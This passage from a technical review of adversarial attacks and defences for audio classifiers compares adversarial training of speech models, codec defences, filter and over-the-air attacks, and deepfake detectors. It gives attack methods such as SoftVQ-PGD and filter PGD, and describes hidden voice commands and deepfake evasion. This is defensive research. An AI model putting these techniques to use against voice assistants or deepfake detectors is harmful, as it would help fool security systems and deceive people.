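- An attack that moves the mixed embedding as far as possible.
- An attack that shapes the perturbation so that the speech tends to mask it for a listener.

The table shows the clean and robust accuracy of the full method in per cent.

| Task | Wav2Vec2, clean | Wav2Vec2, robust | HuBERT, clean | HuBERT, robust | WavLM, clean | WavLM, robust |
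|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 92.3 | 67.4 | 91.2 | 69.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| Intent | 91.6 | 66.7 | 94.5 | 72.5 | 94.4 | 71.1 |
| Speaker | 83.6 | 37.7 | 86.8 | 41.5 | 90.9 | 44.4 |
| Emotion | 64.0 | 29.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 | 67.7 | 34.0 |

On average across the twelve combinations, robust accuracy was 50.4 points higher and clean accuracy 3.2 points lower than with ordinary classifiers on the unmodified models. Stabilising the layers accounted for 46.4 points of the gain in robust accuracy. Widening the margin added the other 4.0 and accounted for 1.1 points of the lost clean accuracy.

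Results varied widely around this average. The keyword and intent classifiers kept roughly three quarters of their clean accuracy under attack, but the speaker and emotion classifiers kept only about half. The emotion classifiers' robust accuracy was 30% to 34%, barely better than that of a classifier that always gives the same answer. If the four emotions were equally common, such a classifier would be right about a quarter of the time, and no attack could lower that. Guessing the speaker would be right less than 0.1% of the time, so the speaker classifiers' robust accuracy of 38% to 44% is real protection, though far too low for a security system.

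The next table compares the defences on Wav2Vec2. The first four columns give robust accuracy for each task, and all figures are percentages. "Last layer" means last-layer training with the full method's separate penalty for changing clean outputs. Training with Schlarmann and colleagues' loss gave nearly the same results. "Adversarial classifier" means the developer trained the final linear classifier on attacked recordings but left the stabilised shared model frozen.

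| Defence | Keywords | Intent | Speaker | Emotion | Mean, robust | Mean, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 86.1 |
| Last layer | 38.2 | 36.1 | 15.6 | 9.8 | 24.9 | 83.2 |
| All layers | 62.2 | 61.0 | 34.8 | 26.5 | 46.1 | 84.0 |
| All layers and wider margin | 67.4 | 66.7 | 37.7 | 29.6 | 50.4 | 82.9 |
| All layers and adversarial classifier | 71.8 | 69.0 | 39.8 | 31.8 | 53.1 | 80.9 |
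| Full adversarial training for each task | 82.9 | 77.5 | 53.0 | 38.7 | 63.0 | 81.6 |

Stabilising all the layers nearly doubled the robust accuracy of last-layer training and lost less clean accuracy. Full adversarial training, which retrains the whole network on attacks for each task, was still 12.6 points more robust than the full method. Training the classifier on attacks closed only 2.7 points of that gap, so most of it must come from the shared model. An embedding made stable for unknown tasks apparently protects each task less well than one trained for it. Speaker and emotion recognition were also the weakest tasks under full adversarial training, which suggests they are harder to protect with any of these methods.

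The attack that moved the embedding furthest did less damage than the attack on the distance to the boundary. On the intent task with Wav2Vec2, the first left 84.6% of recordings correctly labelled and the second left 68.3%. As in the two-class example, a shorter movement towards the boundary does more harm than a longer one in another direction. Only 66.7% of recordings stayed correctly labelled under all four attacks, so an evaluation that used only the first attack would have overstated the intent classifier's robustness by 18 points.

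### When stable embeddings are useless

Mousavi and colleagues also trained versions of the shared model with parts of the method removed. The table gives changes from the unmodified Wav2Vec2, averaged over the four tasks and without the wider margin.

| Training of the shared model | Movement of the embedding | Clean accuracy, points | Robust accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | −37.5% | −3.0 | +22.6 |
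| Plain average of all layers | −72.9% | −2.2 | +39.3 |
| All layers, weighted to the worst | −81.8% | −2.1 | +43.8 |
| The same, free to change clean outputs | −93.2% | −20.8 | +13.5 |

The embeddings moved least in the last version, but its mean robust accuracy was the lowest of the four, at about 16%. Its mean clean accuracy fell to about 65%.

The condition explains how this can happen. If a model shrinks every embedding to a tenth of its length, attacks move the embeddings a tenth as far, but the distances to the boundaries shrink just as much, so nothing improves. Shrinking alone would not lower clean accuracy, because a retrained classifier could scale the embeddings back up. The loss of 21 points therefore suggests that the model also discarded information the tasks needed. Reducing movement helps only if embeddings of different classes stay far apart.

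Training on a plain average across all the layers gave 16.7 points more robust accuracy than training on the last layer alone. Giving extra weight to the worst layer added another 4.5 points.

### When the method becomes cheaper

On a single RTX 4090 graphics card, stabilising the shared model took 18.9 hours. Widening the margin took 0.37 hours for each task, and full adversarial training took 10.7. For n tasks, the costs in hours are therefore

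shared model: 18.9 + 0.37n

full adversarial training: 10.7n

| Tasks | Shared model, hours | Full adversarial training, hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 19.6 | 21.4 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 42.8 |
| 15 | 24.5 | 160.5 |

The total times are equal at 18.9 / (10.7 − 0.37) = 1.8 tasks, so the method saves time from the second task on. This leaves out the time for ordinary training of each classifier on clean audio, which Mousavi and colleagues do not report. If that training takes more than about 0.9 hours per task, the method saves time only from the third task on.

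Full adversarial training takes less compute and is more robust when there is only one classifier to protect. When there are many, stabilising the embeddings takes less compute but gives up 12.6 points of robust accuracy, so the choice depends on whether the saved compute is worth that loss. Anyone who downloads a model that someone else has already stabilised needs only the compute for each task.

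*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes a defence for image encoders that is also meant to protect many tasks with one round of adversarial training. The paper cites an earlier defence that developers had to repeat for each task and that lowered clean accuracy from 82% to 69%. The new system combines two adversarially trained encoders with one trained on clean images and relies on whichever is more confident. It assumes an attacker who works from the public encoders, a weaker opponent than the one Mousavi and colleagues tested.

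### How far the protection extends

All the attacks on the stabilised models changed the waveform digitally, so the perturbations did not have to work after being played through a loudspeaker in a room. The attacks were also untargeted, but this matters less because untargeted attacks are harder to resist. When Mousavi and colleagues varied the attack budget from 24 to 36 dB on the intent task with Wav2Vec2, the ranking of the methods did not change.

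They stabilised each of the three models only once. The results are averages over three training runs of the task classifier, and robust accuracy usually varied by about 1 point between runs. That variation does not measure how much the results would differ if the same model were stabilised again. The advantage of 22 points over last-layer training appeared on all three models and is unlikely to be chance. The 4.5 points gained by weighting the worst layer come from one model and are less certain.

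The shared model also has to stay frozen while the classifier is trained. Nern and colleagues adapted an adversarially trained image model to a new task. With a linear classifier on the frozen model, robust accuracy was 42%. Retraining the whole model on clean images raised clean accuracy from 71% to 94% but lowered robust accuracy to 4%. With another pretrained model, however, full retraining gave higher robust accuracy than freezing. A developer who retrains a stabilised speech model should therefore test its robustness again.

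Nafez and colleagues offer a different defence for developers who do retrain the whole model. They train the private recogniser on perturbations computed partly on the original public model, and keep its internal representation of attacked speech close to the public model's representation of clean speech. This reduced the average word error rate from 92.6% to 27.8% under attacks crafted using the public model. The defence is designed to stop attackers who cannot obtain the private model's weights, and developers have to repeat it for every recogniser.

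Protection may also fail on unfamiliar data. Nern and colleagues took a model trained to resist attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and used it frozen to classify small pictures of clothing. Clean accuracy was 87% and robust accuracy was 0%. Attacks moved the embeddings of the clothing pictures about 40 times as far as those of the photographs. The speech results are more encouraging, because Mousavi and colleagues stabilised their models on Common Voice and tested them on four other datasets. But all four contain speech, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protection would carry over to music or birdsong. Before labelling any data, a developer can check for the problem by measuring how far attacks move the embeddings of recordings from the new task.

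## Attacks that were not used in training

The attacks on the stabilised speech models all added a computed perturbation to a sound file, at the same 30 dB used in training. An attacker doesn't have to keep to those conditions. The table lists five ways an attack can differ from those used in training, and summarises the evidence for adversarially trained audio classifiers.

| Difference from the training attack | What researchers have tested | What they apparently have not |
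|---|---|---|
| Another algorithm, same norm and budget | Speaker and command classifiers, against other losses, more steps and black-box searches; most protection remains | Broad sets of attacks on sounds other than speech |
| A larger budget | Speaker networks at up to five times the training limit, and filters on three datasets; accuracy falls | Budgets matched for loudness across datasets |
| Another norm | Training on l-infinity attacks and testing on l2 attacks, for speakers and spoken digits; some protection remains | l1 attacks, and training on l2 attacks with tests on l-infinity ones |
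| A change other than additive noise | PGD training against the removal of speech components, with no protection; filter training against filters, with some | PGD training against filters, and filter training against PGD |
| Sound played through the air | No published figures | All tasks |

### A different algorithm within the same budget

An adversarially trained classifier may still be vulnerable to attacks that were not used in training. Training attacks only approximate the perturbation that causes the highest loss within the allowed budget, and a different algorithm may find perturbations that they missed. If the loss were low even for the worst perturbation, it would be low for every attack with the same budget.

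Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training*, tried to close this gap by generating the training attacks from three losses at once. They kept the 251 LibriSpeech speakers, the eight-layer network design and the limit of 0.002 per sample from the team's earlier speaker experiment. In each of ten steps, the attack raised the sum

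L_adv = L_CE + L_FS + L_M

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss. L_M is a margin loss based on the Carlini–Wagner attack. It depends on the gap between the true speaker's score and the highest other score, and optimising it shifts that gap until a wrong speaker's score is 50 higher than the true speaker's.

L_FS, the feature-scattering loss, ignores the labels. It compares the network's outputs for a batch of clean recordings with its outputs for the perturbed batch:

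L_FS = min over T of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ · [1 − cos(f(xᵢ), f(x′ⱼ))]

The matrix T pairs clean outputs with perturbed ones to minimise the total distance between them, and the attack then increases the distance between the two batches. The attack leaves out the labels partly because a perturbation computed from a label can reveal that label. The network may then learn to identify the speaker from the perturbation itself, a problem known as label leaking.

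The table gives accuracy in per cent. All the attacks change each sample by at most 0.002, and those in the last three columns take 40 steps.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FGSM | 97.6 | 57.0 | 9.6 | 12.4 | 77.5 |
| Feature scattering, 10 steps | 96.1 | 82.9 | 53.2 | 32.5 | 96.5 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 97.3 | 88.8 | 75.6 | 75.3 | 96.4 |
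| Hybrid, 10 steps | 97.7 | 90.1 | 78.8 | 78.5 | 96.7 |

The hybrid method scored 3.29 points higher than PGD training under the PGD attack and 3.18 points higher under the Carlini–Wagner attack. These gains are small compared with the difference between the team's two experiments. Under ten steps of PGD, PGD training reached 78% in this experiment and 48% in the earlier one, perhaps because the model trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 30.

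The 40-step attacks mainly test whether more steps break the defence, because each uses a loss that was already part of the hybrid training. Pal and colleagues call these attacks "unseen" because training used only ten steps. They left l1 attacks, l2 attacks and attacks masked by louder speech to future work.

The single-loss rows give better evidence about generalisation. The network trained only on PGD kept 96% accuracy against feature scattering, while the network trained only on feature scattering kept 53% against PGD and 33% against the Carlini–Wagner attack. Training on the stronger attack therefore protected against the weaker one much more than the reverse. Feature scattering gave the weakest defence of the three losses when used alone, but the best pair of losses included it under both PGD and Carlini–Wagner.

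Chen and colleagues also tested their PGD-trained speaker network, AudioNet, against attacks less similar to PGD. SirenAttack, for example, uses no gradients and moves a swarm of candidate perturbations towards the ones that work best. Under this attack, the PGD-trained network was 87% accurate, compared with 0.4% for the undefended network. Its accuracy was 56% under an l-infinity version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, close to the 54% under PGD. None of the other l-infinity attacks reduced accuracy more than PGD, which gives some support to Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about gradient attacks.

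#### Neural codecs and the choice of attack

A defence that works by blocking the gradient is far more sensitive to the attack algorithm. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) placed three neural codecs (EnCodec, DAC and Mimi) before two speech recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. Neither the codecs nor the recognisers had been trained on attacks, and the task was transcription, so the study isn't direct evidence about classifiers. But it holds the norm fixed and changes only how the attacker computes the gradient.

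Each codec turns sound into vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook. A second codebook encodes the difference between the vector and that entry, a third encodes the remaining error, and so on. The copy of the speech is coarse with only a few codebooks, and adding more preserves finer detail, including more of any perturbation.

Like rounding, choosing the nearest entry leaves the attacker no gradient to follow. Prescott and colleagues compared three ways of dealing with this, each with 100 steps. Plain PGD ignored the codec and attacked the recogniser alone. The second attack ran the codec but treated it as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. The third, SoftVQ-PGD, replaced the nearest entry with a weighted average of all entries:

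wⱼ = exp(−‖r − eⱼ‖² / τ) / Σₖ exp(−‖r − eₖ‖² / τ)

Here r is the vector to encode, the e's are the codebook entries, and τ falls from about 1 to 0.1 during the attack. If a codebook has two entries, 0 and 1, the real codec returns 0 for both r = 0.40 and r = 0.45. With τ = 0.1, the soft version returns 0.12 and 0.27, so the attacker has a gradient to follow towards the point where the real codec switches from 0 to 1.

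The table gives Whisper's word error rate in per cent under the first two attacks, with the limit per sample. Its rate on clean speech was 5.3%. Rates can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.

| Processing | PGD that ignores the codec, 0.001 | Codec treated as no change, 0.005 | Codec treated as no change, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | – | – |
| MP3 | 19.6 | 59.2 | 107.5 |
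| Opus | 19.2 | 21.9 | 55.1 |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.5 | 7.1 | 24.7 |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.1 | 7.0 | 16.1 |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.9 | 7.0 | 23.2 |

The neural codecs' results look suspiciously good here. An attacker who knew about the codec and had five times the budget did less damage than one who ignored it, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. Prescott and colleagues also found that the codec-aware attack barely raised the loss it was supposed to maximise.

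SoftVQ-PGD caused substantially more errors than either of the other attacks at a limit of 0.005 when the codec used a small or moderate number of codebooks. A moderate number had seemed best under plain PGD, but that advantage largely disappeared under SoftVQ-PGD. Prescott and colleagues used one fixed schedule for τ and no restarts, so an attacker who tuned the schedule or added restarts might cause even more errors.

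Older compression methods could be worse than no defence. Under plain PGD, wav2vec 2.0 got 10% of words wrong, and adding MP3 or Opus compression raised the error rate to about 17%.

### A larger budget

Adversarial training does not directly train a network to resist perturbations larger than the training budget. Once a decision boundary lies just outside that budget, moving it further away only slightly lowers the worst-case loss within the budget. Robust accuracy should therefore fall as the attacker's budget grows.

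Pal and colleagues attacked networks trained at a perturbation limit of 0.002, using 100-step PGD with limits from 0.001 to 0.01. The largest limit is five times the training limit, or 14 dB louder. Every network became less accurate as the limit grew, and the hybrid network's accuracy approached zero, which Pal and colleagues take as evidence against gradient masking.

Larger perturbation budgets are realistic if listeners don't notice or don't care. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021), 30 volunteers listened to recordings that carried a hidden command for a speech recogniser. At 16 dB, they heard talking in the perturbation 26% of the time and could make out the command 3% of the time. At 6 dB, these figures were 95% and 44%. An attacker can therefore make the perturbation much louder than the usual 30 dB budget allows before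 a listener understands what is happening, although most listeners noticed something odd at 16 dB.

### Another norm

The gap between norms is easiest to see with a recording of only two samples, which can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. Changing the first sample moves the point left or right, and changing the second moves it up or down.

If a recording has two samples, an attacker who may change each sample by at most 1 can reach any point in a square two units wide, centred on the recording. An l2 attacker with the same maximum energy can reach any point in the circle through the square's corners, which has a radius of √2, or about 1.41. The circle contains the whole square and extends about 0.41 beyond the middle of each side.

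Now suppose adversarial training on the square has moved the decision boundary to a vertical line 1.1 to the right of the recording. The square doesn't reach the line, so the classifier is perfectly robust to perturbations within the square. But the l2 attacker can cross the line by moving the first sample by 1.2 and leaving the second unchanged. This perturbation has an energy of 1.44, less than the energy of 2 at the square's corners.

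Conversely, a network trained on a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square, may fail at the square's corners.

The mismatch grows with the number of samples. In one second of audio, an l2 attacker with enough energy to change every sample by the usual limit of 0.002 can instead change a single sample by 126 times that limit.

A linear classifier shows why training against attacks in one norm might not help against attacks in the other. With weights w, the l-infinity attacker can shift the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the l2 attacker can shift it by ε√n · ‖w‖₂. For n = 2 samples and ε = 1, the weights (0.71, 0.71) let both attackers shift the score by 1.41. The weights (1, 0) lower the l-infinity attacker's shift to 1 but leave the l2 attacker's at 1.41. Training against the l-infinity attacker would therefore favour the second set of weights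 without reducing the l2 attacker's shift.

Real networks do somewhat better than this. Training AudioNet on l-infinity PGD attacks also made l2 attacks harder. The l2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack still fooled the trained network every time, but the average perturbation it needed rose from 56 dB below the speech to 37 dB below, an almost ninefold increase in its norm.

The protection was still weaker than the l-infinity result suggests. L-infinity PGD left 54% accuracy with perturbations about 30 dB below the speech, while the l2 attack reduced accuracy to zero with perturbations 7 dB quieter on average. The spoken-digit classifier that Wu and colleagues trained on l-infinity attacks lost only 6 percentage points of robust accuracy when PGD was given an l2 budget instead. The two results are hard to compare because that classifier had ten classes and the attack on it had a fixed budget.

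### Removing parts of the sound

The Kenansville attack, from *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), deletes the weakest components of the speech, raising the threshold for deletion until the system makes a mistake. It needs about 15 queries and no knowledge of the model. According to the paper, the attack works because people ignore these faint components but recognisers have learned to depend on them, much like the weak cues in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

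Adversarial training with PGD did not protect AudioNet against Kenansville at all. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the kind of attack, since Kenansville processes the signal and PGD optimises a perturbation. The size of Kenansville's changes may also be a reason. On their other speaker recogniser, these changes were on average only 8.7 dB below the speech, so they had over 100 times the energy of a perturbation 30 dB below it. PGD training might also have failed against an additive perturbation that large.

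People can still understand speech altered by this attack. In a listening test with altered words, they correctly transcribed 92% of a male speaker's recordings and 100% of a female speaker's, compared with 98% of the originals for both. A decibel limit on the alteration is therefore a poor measure of how much the attack disturbs a listener.

When Chen and colleagues trained on examples from the Kenansville attack itself, robustness did not improve and clean accuracy fell sharply. They suspect that these examples are too close to the decision boundary to be useful for training. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, had warned that the signal processing in such attacks could give attacked and ordinary recordings similar features, so that training on them would lower accuracy without improving robustness.

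An appendix to the 2019 paper reports slightly more encouraging results. Keyword recognisers for ten words were trained on speech after removing components weaker than a fixed share of the strongest one. They resisted the attack better than the ordinary recogniser, but clean accuracy fell from 85% to 79% at a threshold of 2%, and to 38% at 32%. The thresholds did not depend on the model's current weaknesses, so the method was closer to augmentation than to adversarial training. The test used only 20 recordings per word, and the paper cautions against treating it as strong evidence of a defence.

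### Filters

A microphone that is weak in the bass, or a room that amplifies certain pitches, multiplies parts of the spectrum and adds nothing. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, turned this into an attack. Their filter h contains one factor for each mel band, constant over the whole recording, and each factor must lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The perturbed spectrogram is

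x′ᵢⱼ = hᵢ · xᵢⱼ

for band i and time frame j. The attack starts with every factor at 1, which changes nothing, and then repeats a modified PGD step:

hᵢ ← clip[ hᵢ + α · sign( Σⱼ ∂L/∂x′ᵢⱼ ) ]

The attack sums the gradient over all the frames in a band because one factor applies to all of them. It clips each factor to the permitted range. It stops when the classifier makes a mistake or the steps run out.

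This rule is not quite the gradient with respect to the filter. By the chain rule, that would be

∂L/∂hᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂x′ᵢⱼ

which gives loud frames more weight. Suppose a band has a loud frame of value 10 with a gradient of −1 and a quiet frame of value 0.1 with a gradient of 2. The plain sum is +1, so the attack raises the factor. The correct derivative is −9.8, so it should have lowered it. An attack with the correct derivative might find more errors.

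#### How strong the filters are

If the spectrogram holds amplitudes, ε translates into decibels as follows.

| ε | Largest boost | Largest cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 dB | 0.9 dB |
| 0.3 | 2.3 dB | 3.1 dB |
| 0.5 | 3.5 dB | 6.0 dB |
| 0.9 | 5.6 dB | 20 dB |
| 1.0 | 6.0 dB | Silence |

Dettmer and colleagues do not specify whether the filter acts before or after the logarithm that most classifiers apply. If it multiplied a band after the logarithm, it would not correspond to a physical filter, which would add a constant to the band at that stage.

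The attacker chooses only 128 numbers for one of the two models and 64 for the other, whereas a spectrogram has thousands of cells. But the changes can be large. With ε = 0.1, the filter can change the spectrogram by 10% of its norm, which is 20 dB below the signal and already ten times the energy that a 30 dB budget allows.

#### What the experiments found

Dettmer and colleagues used two models pretrained on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds: PaSST, a transformer that takes spectrograms as input, and CNN14, a convolutional network. They trained each model on ESC-50, Speech Commands and NSynth with five random seeds. Training already included masked bands, random volume changes and mixtures of recordings.

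The standard models lost accuracy on all three datasets even when ε was small, so this augmentation had not made them robust to filters. The attack found significantly more errors than a random search for filters in every case except CNN14 on NSynth.

Dettmer and colleagues then trained PaSST adversarially on filters, with one model per dataset for each ε from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. All of these models, even those trained with a very small ε, withstood filters better than the standard models. Their robustness fell once the attack's ε exceeded the ε used in training, as it had with additive noise. Models trained with a larger ε lost some clean accuracy, though Dettmer and colleagues describe the loss as slight. ESC-50 remained the easiest dataset to attack, possibly because it had only 1,200 training recordings.

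Training took up to ten times as long on the two larger datasets. Each setting had only one model, so the results do not show how much the benefit varies between training runs.

At ε = 1, the attacker can set every factor to zero and silence the recording. All silenced recordings look the same to the classifier, so it has to give them the same label. On ESC-50, which has 50 equally common classes, it could then be right for at most 2% of recordings, however robust its training. Any accuracy above 2% at ε = 1 therefore reflects a weak search, and neither the attack nor the random search found the silencing filter reliably. The gradient may not have led there because the recording mostly gets quieter on the way to silence, and the models had learned to cope with changes in volume.

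#### Do filters and noise protect against each other?

Dettmer and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on additive perturbations resists filters, or whether one trained on filters resists additive perturbations. The answer follows partly from the sizes of the perturbations. Multiplying a frequency band by 1.03 is the same as adding 3% of it, so a very mild filter is also a small additive perturbation. An additive budget of 30 dB covers filters up to about ε = 0.03, but the mildest setting used for filter training allowed ε up to 0.1.

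Additive attacks and filter attacks can each make changes that the other cannot. For example, if two bands have levels 6 and 1, an additive limit of 1 lets the attacker reach 5 to 7 in the first band and 0 to 2 in the second. A filter with ε = 0.5 can reach 3 to 9 in the first and 0.5 to 1.5 in the second. Training on noise therefore misses most of the filter's range in the louder band, while training on filters misses part of the additive range in the quieter one.

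Dettmer and colleagues believe they were the first to investigate such attacks. In a related earlier study, *Effective and Inconspicuous Over-the-Air Adversarial Examples with Adaptive Filtering* (2021), O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues attacked audio classifiers with filters meant to survive playback. They call their attack "multiplicative rather than additive" and point out that it adds no noise to silent passages, where a listener would notice it most. The newer study adds a filter that stays constant over time and a test of adversarial training.

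### Sound played through the air

A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone together act as a filter and also add noise. An attacker who expects this can look for a perturbation that works on average over many rooms:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of E[ L(θ, r ∗ (x + δ) + n, y) ]

Here r is the response of one room and its equipment, ∗ is convolution (adding up the delayed echoes), n is background noise, and E is the average over many combinations of r and n.

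In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reported that their perturbations stopped working when played aloud, but they expected later ones to succeed. *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations* (2021) accounted for room acoustics. A laptop played the perturbation while a person nearby spoke to the system. Because the voice was live, detectors of replayed speech rejected this attack less easily than attacks played entirely through a loudspeaker. By 2023, *AdvSV*, a dataset of played and re-recorded attacks on speaker verification, included attacks made using substitute models, with success rates above 50%.

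Perturbations meant to be played through a speaker are usually much louder than those in digital tests. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms* describes one such attack, NI-Occam, which hides a command in other audio without querying the target device. Its recordings triggered five voice assistants 52% of the time when played from a portable speaker 15 cm away in a quiet laboratory. The perturbations averaged 9.7 dB below the original audio, about 20 dB louder than a 30 dB budget allows.

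The same paper comes closest to testing adversarial training against a playback attack. It trained a speech recogniser on ten-step PGD examples, using five hours of speech, and tested each version on ten NI-Occam recordings.

| Training limit per sample | Word error rate on clean speech | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.7% | 10 of 10 |
| 0.002 | 19.8% | 3 of 10 |
| 0.004 | 31.5% | 1 of 10 |
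| 0.006 | 58.2% | 0 of 10 |

These figures are weak evidence of protection. The attack succeeds only if the recogniser outputs the attacker's command, and a recogniser that gets 58% of ordinary words wrong will probably get the command wrong too. Ten recordings is also a very small sample, the system transcribes speech instead of classifying it, and the paper does not state that anyone played these recordings aloud.

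No one appears to have published robust accuracy for an adversarially trained audio classifier on attacks played through the air. Chen and colleagues left such tests to future work, arguing that digital attacks are stronger because playback distorts the perturbation. This is true when the perturbation is the same, but an attacker who plans for playback may use a much louder one. The microphone also picks up the room's echo and noise, which makes even unattacked recordings harder to classify.

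Other defences have been tested on real equipment. In *Towards More Robust Keyword Spotting for Voice Assistants*, Ahmed, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested their keyword spotter, EKOS, over the air on ordinary devices and commercial assistants. They report that it made adversarial activations harder to produce without lowering ordinary accuracy. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) is about detecting attacks played over the air against speaker verification, so that a system can reject them without recognising the speaker correctly.

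A comparable test of adversarial training would play clean and attacked recordings in several rooms, to classifiers with and without the training. The clean recordings are needed to separate errors caused by the attack from errors caused by the room.

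## Adversarial training of voice deepfake detectors

Voice deepfake detectors, which label speech as real or synthetic, are harder to defend than most audio classifiers. Unlike birdsong, synthetic speech usually comes from someone who wants it to be misclassified. That person controls the whole recording, can process it in any way that keeps the voice convincing, and can test it on public detectors first.

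Synthetic speech also keeps changing, because each new generator leaves different traces. An attacker can even train the generator to evade detectors. *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes a text-to-speech system with a vocoder trained partly on the loss of deepfake detectors. Its speech also evaded detectors that were not used in training.

Phone lines, apps and websites compress and filter real speech too. In *Training Speech Deepfake Detectors Against Worst-Case Filters*, Alavi (2026) measured an equal error rate of 0.5% for a detector on ASVspoof 2019, the source of its training data. On In-the-Wild, a set of recordings from the internet, the rate was 11.0% before any attack. According to *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruptions*, most detectors cope well with noise but less well with compression,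 especially by neural codecs.

### Twelve detectors under attack

*Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025) compares twelve detectors on five datasets. Six detectors take waveforms as input and six take spectrograms. All twelve were trained on ASVspoof 2019, ASVspoof 2021 and CodecFake, while ASVspoof 2024 and WaveFake were used only for testing.

Four of the attacks are statistical, meaning that they do not depend on the detector. They shift the pitch, smooth the waveform with a median filter, add Gaussian noise or round the samples more coarsely. The other four use the detector's gradient: FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary, treating it as flat.

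The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), averaged over detectors and datasets. The AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real recording. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate the real recording as more likely to be fake.

| Attack | Waveform detectors | Spectrogram detectors |
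|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Pitch shift | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Median filter | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Coarser rounding | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| FGSM | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| PGD | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| DeepFool | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Two waveform detectors were the most robust, and Uddin and colleagues attribute this to better modelling of how speech changes over time. The stronger of the two scored 0.83 without an attack, 0.81 under noise and 0.79 under DeepFool, but only 0.29 under PGD. It scored 0.91 after median filtering, so the filter may have made the fakes easier to spot. Among the spectrogram designs, CORE, which is trained to give consistent answers to different versions of the same input, did best under noise and DeepFool, but scored only 0.57 and 0.42.

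The size of these drops is hard to interpret because the FGSM attacks used perturbation limits of up to 0.2 per sample, 100 times the usual 0.002, and the results do not separate large perturbations from small ones.

Some of the spectrogram figures also cannot be right. A detector with an equal error rate of e detects at least a fraction 1 − e of the fakes at every false-alarm rate above e, so its AUC must be at least (1 − e)². For one detector under FGSM on ASVspoof 2019, the paper lists an equal error rate of 24%, which requires an AUC of at least 0.58, but it gives the AUC as 0.52. Several other entries also have AUCs below the minimum. The waveform results are therefore better evidence than the comparison between the two groups.

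Uddin and colleagues then retrained four of the best detectors on attacked recordings with randomly chosen attack settings. After retraining, the two waveform detectors averaged 0.76 under attack, compared with 0.81 on unaltered audio before retraining. The two spectrogram detectors averaged 0.83, compared with 0.89. The recovery looks large, but the paper does not break it down by attack. A detector could reach such an average by performing well under noise and pitch shifts while still failing under PGD.

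### Adversarial training at high frequencies

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Hear You*, trained a waveform detector called RawNet3 and then filtered the low frequencies out of its test recordings. It kept recognising real speech until the filter's cutoff reached about 4 kHz, and fake speech until the cutoff reached about 6 kHz. Its decisions therefore depended heavily on high frequencies, which contribute little to what a listener hears. Attacks confined to high frequencies were also more effective than attacks confined to low ones.

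Simply discarding the high frequencies would not work, because the low ones do not contain enough information to train a good detector. Zhang and colleagues instead proposed frequency-selective adversarial training, or F-SAT, which hardens the detector in the range where it is weakest:

1. A short-time Fourier transform gives the magnitude and phase of every frequency in each short window of the recording.
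2. Two steps of PGD change only the magnitudes between 4 and 8 kHz, in the direction that raises the loss. With a 512-point transform and 16,000 samples per second, these are bins 128 to 256.
3. The program combines the new magnitudes with the old phases and converts the result back into a waveform.
4. The detector trains on both versions of the recording, with the loss L(clean) + 0.1 · L(perturbed).

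The third step ensures that every training example is a playable sound.

The table shows the percentage of real and fake recordings that the detector labelled correctly. "Distortions" means training also applied random everyday distortions, such as noise and filtering. The attacks took two steps, and the result for the spectrum attack is an average over four frequency ranges.

| Training | Clean, real | Clean, fake | Waveform attack, real | Waveform attack, fake | Spectrum attack, real | Spectrum attack, fake |
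|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1 | 75.9 | 97.9 | 3.5 | 80.4 | 8.3 |
| Distortions | 97.6 | 94.7 | 74.7 | 66.1 | 63.0 | 57.3 |
| Distortions and waveform adversarial training | 94.7 | 82.5 | 87.1 | 12.4 | 66.5 | 15.2 |
| Distortions and F-SAT | 97.5 | 96.4 | 90.2 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 91.5 |

The distortions accounted for nearly all the improvement on clean audio, raising average accuracy from 86.0% to 96.2%. F-SAT added another 0.8 points. It helped more under attack, raising the share of fakes detected from 66% to 88% when the attack changed the waveform.

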